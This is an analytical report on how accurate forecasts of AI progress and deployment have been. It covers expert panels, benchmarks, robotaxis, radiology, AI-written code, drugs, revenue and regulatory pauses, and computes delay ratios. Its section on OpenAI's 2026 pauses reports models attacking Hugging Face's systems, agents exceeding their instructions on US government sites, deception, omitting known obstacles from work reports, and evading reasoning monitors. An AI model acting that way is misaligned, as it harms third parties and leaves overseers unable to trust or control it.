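FRI now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts. Most of the forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence that AI company leaders warn about. Wide disagreement among the experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

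One of the panel's forecasts was almost out of date before the survey closed. On 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 80% of software tasks that take an expert an hour and a half. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The model had probably existed for some time before that, which would put the panel in the same position as the Japanese respondents who predicted cloned livestock after Dolly's birth.

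In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date of agreement was 2050. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. These forecasts depend partly on what panel members will think in future, and questions about future opinions are easy to misread. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its summary of the panel's first results, after criticism of how it had presented the answers to another such question.

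A forecast of AI capabilities can quickly become outdated. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These results measure the speed of progress, but they don't measure anyone's error without a dated forecast to compare them with. Because a model's score can depend on the setup, a forecaster would need to name the setup in advance.

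### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an unproven conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used it as an example of a problem for which nobody could sensibly predict a solution date, because a proof would depend on new insight instead of steady work. They thought its age suggested that a proof was not imminent.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

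The expert panel had considered this kind of achievement a year earlier. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Experts who gave low chances often argued that such problems needed kinds of ideas that language models couldn't produce. Many of those who gave high chances cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems.

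The resolution criterion makes these forecasts hard to score. The Clay institute must recognise the proof, and it waits at least two years after publication, so the 2026 proof can't count for the 2027 forecast. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Under the official criterion, the experts' 10% for 2027 will probably prove too high, even though most of them expected the mathematics to take much longer than it did.

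We can estimate when the experts expected a proof by drawing a straight line between 20% in 2030 and 60% in 2040. The line reaches 50% in about 2038, and subtracting the two-year wait gives 2036, nearly 11 years after the survey. The proof came after about 14 months. But the experts had not ruled out an early proof, so one surprise doesn't show that their probabilities were miscalibrated.

Other forecasters were also cautious. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people contributed. The question requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof, but Alpöge guided Claude for part of the work. Traders on Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance that it would happen between 2025 and 2029.

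### Recent forecasts that came too early

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming superhuman. By December, two of its authors expected this to start later. A comment on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) gives their revised dates as 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2030 for Eli Lifland. If either is right, the delay ratio will be about 2 or more.

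They soon became less confident that progress was slow. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. AI agents had improved at coding faster than the two forecasters had expected. A forecast date can therefore move later and then earlier within a few months, which suggests paying at least as much attention to the uncertainty as to the latest median.

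The calculations behind such dates can be very sensitive to their starting point. One model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from how much AI currently speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate is a factor of 2, and he thinks the part above 1 doubles every five months. After 15 months of such growth, that part would be 8 and the full factor 9. A starting factor of 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, would grow to only 1.32, while a starting factor of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would grow to 25.

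Hassabis's forecast was also slightly too early. He expected an AI proof in 12 to 18 months, and if any Millennium problem counts, the first came after 22. But he was referring to a particular problem, which press reports later identified as one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Strictly, then, a rival company's proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not fulfil his forecast.

### Did trends predict better than people?

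Simple trends have usually done at least as well as expert judgement. In FRI's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than the rule. The comparison covers all 38 questions settled by 2025, not only those about AI. Many were about rare events or things that change slowly, so the rule may do less well on AI questions alone. Armstrong, Sotala and Óhéigeartaigh also conclude that models are superior to expert judgement, based on five case studies in *The Errors, Insights, and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions*.

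Forecasts that extend a past trend are too low when progress speeds up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and its highest score was 154 in December 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 166 or 167 by early November. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

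Judgement did slightly better here. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave the highest probability, 29%, to a score of 170 to 175, and their prices imply a median of about 172. They still gave a 1.8% chance to a final score below 155, so these prices are probably from early in the year. It may be best to start with the trend and then ask what could make it accelerate.

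### Delay ratios and calibration

The ratios below are new calculations. For the expert panel, the predicted wait is the 11-year estimate above.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: computer chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995: program overtakes Kasparov | 2 years | 2 years | 1.0 |
| Hypermind, 2021: about 50% on MATH | 46 months | 10 months | 0.2 |
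| Hassabis, January 2025: a Millennium problem | 15 months | 22 months | 1.5 |
| Expert panel, 2025: a Millennium problem | 11 years | 14 months | 0.1 |
| Cotra, January 2026: 169 on the Epoch index | 11.5 months | Under 10 months | Below 0.9 |
| Public, April 2026: three-hour tasks at 80% success | 8 months | 18 days | Below 0.1 |

The median for the five forecasts made since 2021 is 0.2, but that isn't a reliable correction factor. Two of the five concern the same proof, and better language models affected all five. The table also leaves out the 2025 survey, which had some of the most accurate forecasts, because its forecasters predicted scores on a fixed date rather than when an event would happen.

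Calibration seems to have improved with practice. The paid forecasters of 2021 and the superforecasters of 2022 gave too little probability to rapid progress, while Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 gave it enough. The people who forecast again after a surprise may be the most skilled or interested, so the improvement might not extend to experts in general.

Predictions of human-level AI would change the overall record, but they don't have final ratios yet. If one accepts the expert panel's view that human-level AI has not arrived, someone who predicted in 1970 that it was 20 years away already has a ratio of actual to predicted time of at least 2.8. Short-term forecasts about tests enter the record much sooner than the long-term forecasts people care about most, which take decades to resolve.

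## How accurate have forecasts of AI deployment been?

Most forecasts of when AI would come into regular use have come true late or have not come true yet. The main exceptions are forecasts about chatbots and the companies that sell them, which gained users and revenue faster than some insiders expected.

Whether a forecast of AI deployment was accurate often depends on whether we read it as predicting availability, use or measurable effect. A product is available when its intended users can get it, is in use when they rely on it regularly, and has a measurable effect when it changes something such as employment, profits or health. As with gene therapy, a product can reach these stages many years apart.

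### Driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2020, car and technology companies often promised to deploy self-driving cars by specific dates. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In March 2018 Waymo said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet by about 2022, which could provide a million trips a day. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

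Ford correctly forecast when a driverless ride service would exist, but wrongly expected to run one itself. Waymo opened one to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Ford gave up in 2022, when it and Volkswagen stopped funding the company developing their self-driving system.

Waymo has since spread to many more places, although the count depends on how one draws a city's boundaries. Compton (2026) counts 14 cities in September 2026 in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, while Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Opening dates are ambiguous too. In early September, Waymo began gradually admitting people who had signed up in San Diego and Tampa. It opened the service to anyone there six weeks later, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage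 in 5 cities* that by the end of October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas.

Regular use is still low. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If the figure of 4 million a month in Herger's title is right for the whole country, Waymo provides about 130,000 trips a day, roughly an eighth of the million it spoke of in 2018 and one for every 1,800 or so American drivers. A service that small can hardly have affected car ownership.

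Growth has been fast, though. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. Four million a month is about 920,000 a week, so rides have been doubling about every nine months. At that rate Waymo would reach a million rides a day in late 2028, and the delay ratio for its 2018 forecast would be about 2.2. The projection may be too optimistic. Hubbard describes a sluggish summer before September's record, and Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger.

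### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better". He added that it might take ten years, a period that ended in autumn 2026.

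Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about how well a machine could do a task from his advice, which also assumed that a machine that did the task well would leave less work for doctors.

On a narrow reading, the prediction came true quickly. In November 2017, researchers at Stanford reported that their CheXNet program detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. That gives a delay ratio of 0.2, but only for one disease and one kind of image.

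Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists has turned out badly. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Training programmes across the United States offered a record number of radiology places in 2025 (Deena Mousa, Works in Progress, 2025). Radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, they would have begun to run short of new specialists in about 2021.

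Radiologists do use AI. Mousa counts more than 700 radiology models that the FDA has cleared for sale. In a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018. These percentages include doctors who use one tool for one kind of scan, so they are weak evidence of how much of the work AI does.

Better image reading has not reduced employment, partly because radiologists do much else. Mousa cites a study in which they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. Even if AI read every image instantly, a radiologist could do at most 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6, times as much work. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the law to companies,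 where human code review has become a bottleneck now that AI writes so much code.

Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing. The Decoder reports that he still thinks he was right about the direction, because AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. That is a different forecast from the one he made in 2016 and is much easier to fulfil.

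### How much code does AI write?

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

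He did not say whose code he meant. The most generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's own. About seven months later, he told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked if AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was "on many teams", but not uniformly.

At the time, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the claim false. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code the company merged into its shared software. The share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted scripts that someone ran once and threw away, but most people who heard the forecast would not have thought of those.

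Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The company considers this measure conservative because some of Claude's work goes unrecorded and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a share prospectus described in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

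The first official figure above 90% is for September, about 18 months after the forecast. The midpoint of Amodei's range was four and a half months, which gives a delay ratio of 4.0. The true ratio could be lower, because Anthropic may have passed 90% before September. If throwaway scripts count and Redwood Research's estimate for them was right, the ratio is about 1.6. Redwood Research expected the forecast to take 9 to 15 months to come true on a reasonable definition, which was much closer than Amodei's range.

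The forecast was less accurate for the software industry as a whole. AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That month, Fortune also reported claims that AI was writing all of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but noted that people in the industry have reasons to exaggerate.

Later figures are higher but measure different things. Google's share comes from Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) and Snap's from TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes the survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) describes a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software. The last row comes from *GitHub's own data shows coding agents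 opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, and GitHub is the largest site where programmers share them.

| Where | When | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code |
| Snap | April 2026 | At least 65% | New code |
| Sonar survey | 2025 | 42% | Code that AI wrote or significantly helped with, by respondents' estimates |
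| JetBrains survey | 2026 | 47% | Code written entirely by AI |
| GitHub | September 2026 | Over 40% | Pull requests started by AI agents |

None of these figures reaches 90%, and EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. For software in general, the delay ratio is therefore at least 4 and rising. It may not rise for long, since the share of pull requests started by agents was 17% as recently as March 2026. Google's share rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% the following April. In spring 2025 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, forecast 95% within five years. His date now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

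### More code, but how much more work?

The share of code written by AI does not measure how much more programmers achieve. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the eightfold increase implies coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though he says some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

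By the third quarter, Anthropic was reporting more than 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to have become over five times as productive in three months, so either the company had changed its measure or AI was producing a lot of low-value code.

In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of programmers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI. Programmers may have become better at judging the savings, may now take AI's help for granted, or may be spending the time they save on checking its output. We can't tell which from the survey, but it shows that use and perceived benefit can move in opposite directions.

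### AI-designed drugs

An AI-designed drug still has to go through human trials, so forecasts for such drugs combine the uncertainties of AI and biotechnology.

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon announced the first trial of an AI-designed drug, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They said finding it had taken less than a year instead of the usual four and a half. The drug did not meet the trial's criteria, and the partners dropped it.

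The best result so far is for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but the highest-dose group had only 18 patients, and many drugs that look good in a small phase 2 trial fail in a larger one.

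In January 2025 Demis Hassabis hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-design company he also runs, would have drugs in trials by the end of the year. A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026. If that date holds, the delay ratio will be about 2.1. His forecast was for the first patient in a trial, the step whose timing gene therapy forecasters generally judged best.

No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by the start of 2026, but that is weak evidence that such drugs are late. The median drug approved in 2025 had taken about ten years from its first trial, according to the IQVIA figures discussed earlier. At that pace, a drug that entered trials in 2020 would reach the market in 2030. Insilico's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, has said he hopes rentosertib will be approved before the end of the decade. The drug entered trials in about 2022, so at the same pace it would be approved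 in about 2032, if it succeeds at all.

How accurate the forecasts were also depends on what counts as an AI drug. In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis medicine, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA authorized that use within the year and fully approved it in 2022. Authorization came quickly because doctors already knew the drug was safe enough for regular use. Someone who had forecast the first approval of a treatment "discovered by AI" could reasonably count this case, although chemists had designed the drug long before.

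Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up drug development through faster design alone. If finding a drug takes four and a half years and testing it takes ten, cutting the first step to one year reduces the total from 14.5 years to 11, which is only about 1.3 times as fast. AI could have a larger effect by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. In a 2024 article in Drug Discovery Today, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had passed phase 2.

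### Forecasts of users and revenue

Some forecasts of AI use were much too low. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of its employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a 2023 article in The Atlantic. The chatbot had a million users within five days.

OpenAI's later expectations were closer, though slightly too high. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that the company aimed to reach a billion users over the following year. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. If growth was steady, ChatGPT passed a billion in about April 2026, which gives a delay ratio of about 1.2. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in 2026, PPC Land reported that October. We can't add the two figures,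 because many people use both products and a monthly count includes people who open an app only once.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected AI models to earn billions of dollars within five years. OpenAI alone earned nearly $4 billion in 2024, so the forecast was about right, though he was recalling it after the event.

A forecast that others recorded beforehand is better evidence. In February 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's most optimistic projection for 2027 was $34.5 billion in revenue. The company's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Sacra puts third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, for a nine-month total of $33.2 billion. At that rate, Anthropic's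 revenue for the year would have passed $34.5 billion in early October. That is 20 months after the report, compared with the nearly 35 projected, so the delay ratio is about 0.6 even against the optimistic case.

Revenue is good evidence that AI is being used, because customers are paying for it. But it doesn't show how much they gain, since some may be buying AI in the hope of savings they never get. It also doesn't show how widely AI is used, since a company can earn a great deal from a few heavy users such as programmers.

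### General work

In January 2025 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that AI agents might that year "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Companies did start selling agents in 2025. But that October, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as design and data analysis. The best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on only 2.5% of the projects.

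Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Two other leading models scored about 21%. So the ability Altman had in mind may have arrived about a year late, at least for many freelance projects.

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The Census figure of a quarter is compatible with Gallup's 53% because the Census counts a small shop and a large bank as one business each, whereas most of the bank's many employees may use AI. People can also use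 AI without their employer's involvement. A forecast that "half of workers will use AI by 2026" would be right if using AI means a few times a year, but badly wrong if it means daily.

The effect on profits is even harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit, however small, was flat at 37%. Companies may need years to reorganize their work around a new tool, and the survey came out in August, before the most capable current models. Even so, the survey gives little support to a forecast that agents would change companies' output in 2025.

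A more ambitious forecast is still open. In the talk where he discussed code, Amodei said AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including any remote work, in two, three or maybe four years, which means between March 2027 and March 2029. He was 70% or 80% confident. The Remote Labor Index suggests he could be right. The odds of success on its freelance projects rose from about 1:39 to 7:10 in 13 months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the success rate would pass 90% around September 2027. But two scores are a weak basis for a trend, and the forecast covers much more than freelance projects.

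### Delay ratios for deployment

The ratios below are new calculations for this report. They follow the method used for biotechnology, except that they treat a predicted year as the end of that year. Where a forecast's meaning is disputable, the table gives an easy test and a strict one.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Easy test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: driverless ride-hailing | 5 years | 0.8 (Waymo in Phoenix) | At least 1.9 (Ford's own service) |
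| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides | 5 years | At least 2.0 | Same |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists | 5 years | 0.2 (one disease on X-rays) | At least 2.0 (the whole job) |
| Waymo, 2018: a million trips a day | 5 years | At least 1.8 | Same |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | 20 months | At least 4.5 | Same |
| OpenAI staff, 2022: 100,000 users of ChatGPT | 1 week | Below 0.7 | Same |
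| OpenAI, 2024: a billion users | 13 months | 1.2 | Same |
| Hassabis, January 2025: Isomorphic drugs in trials | 11 months | 2.1, if the new date holds | Same |
| Anthropic, February 2025: yearly revenue of $34.5 billion | 35 months | 0.6 | Same |
| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code | 4.5 months | 1.6 (Anthropic, with scripts) | 4.0 (Anthropic's first official figure) |

For AI deployment, the median is 1.4 on the easy tests and at least 1.9 on the strict ones. For AI capabilities, the median is 0.2 among forecasts made since 2021. Forecasters have therefore tended to predict too late a date for AI doing well on tests and too early a date for people depending on it, sometimes in the same field.

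The three forecasts about users and revenue have a median of about 0.7, while the other seven have a median of about 2 on the strict tests. Anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT on the day it came out, and a wrong answer usually did little harm. A robotaxi company needs cars, depots and permission for each new area, and a mistake can kill someone. Programming falls in between. Anthropic could adopt its own tools at once, but most companies have older software, and somebody has to check what the AI writes.

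Self-interest explains fewer of the forecasting errors. Ford, Lyft, Waymo and Tesla all wanted investors to believe that driverless cars were close, which might explain why the dates they predicted were too early. But Anthropic had the same motive when it projected its revenue, and even its most optimistic figure was too low. Hinton had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the threat to radiologists, and he seems instead to have treated one part of their job as the whole job.

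These ten forecasts are no more representative than the gene therapy predictions that people remember. Several came from companies describing their own plans, which are partly targets.

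## Could accidents or regulatory pauses delay AI as they affected gene therapy?

Accidents have interrupted AI several times, but each interruption stopped one company or one country, usually for weeks or months, while competitors carried on. Forecasts need only a small allowance for pauses like these. A long pause across the whole field is unlikely in any single year, but it could make a forecast wrong by a decade.

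### Two car accidents and a block on ChatGPT

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber stopped its road tests for about nine months, and Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state. Toyota and Nvidia briefly suspended their own tests, but Waymo kept going. Uber sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020.

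Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did not recover. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then halted its driverless service everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. Waymo, a rival, kept its permits, and California allowed it to expand into Los Angeles about four months after Cruise's suspension.

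Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. ChatGPT remained available in most other countries during the block.

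The self-driving car accidents reduced the number of competitors more than they slowed Waymo, the leader. They may also have made Waymo more cautious, which a count of suspensions would not show.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI separately found that Astra, an unreleased model, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause development. The company stopped some training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) describes as OpenAI's first pause in AI development over safety.

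The pause covered part of the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work and most research continued. News of Astra's delay came out on 7 August. OpenAI's safety report on the finished model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September, only 27 days later.

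OpenAI halted training again in late September after learning that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company set no end date and expected to "hit pause" again.

Two days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), from the Associated Press, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks,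 and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorized behaviour.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). That was 50 days after the decision and 17 to 47 days after the planned launch, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended. A forecast that OpenAI would release a better model than GPT-6 Astra by the end of 2026 would have come true, but one that specified GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed.

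The fifty-day delay shows how long OpenAI needed to produce a version it was willing to sell, and probably not how long it takes to stop a model from deceiving. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's own account, in which the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

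| Interruption | Who imposed it | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's road tests, 2018 | Uber and Arizona | About 9 months | Waymo's tests |
| Cruise's driverless service, 2023 | California, then Cruise | Permanent | Waymo's service |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | About 4 weeks | ChatGPT in most other countries |
| Some OpenAI training, summer 2026 | OpenAI | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Most of OpenAI's research, rivals' work |
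| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Never released, successor after 50 days | Rivals' releases |

The pauses of 2026 had no visible effect on the best AI test scores. In November the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was above its earlier trend, although it might have been higher without the pauses.

### Pauses under discussion in late 2026

AI companies may already be holding back their most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and we can't tell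 from so few people how common either view is among thousands of employees. But Anthropic said publicly that it might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

A company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories. Voluntary commitments are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but weakened that promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

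The main federal measure is voluntary too. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. An auditor might find a reason to delay a model, but the deadlines don't require anyone to stop work.

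A bill and a lawsuit could each halt some AI development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, Reason reported in November. It has not become law. Trump would have to sign it unless Congress overrode his veto, and he has said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco under California's laws on unfair business practices. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal.

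The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). A forecaster who expected these duties to slow AI in Europe in 2026 would have expected the slowdown too early.

### Permission and private use

The FDA could halt gene therapy trials in 2003 because gene therapies need its permission to be tested or sold. Most AI developers need no such permission, so a government that wants to stop them usually has to find another law that applies, as Italy did with data protection law. California could stop Cruise quickly because driverless cars, unlike most AI products, need a permit.

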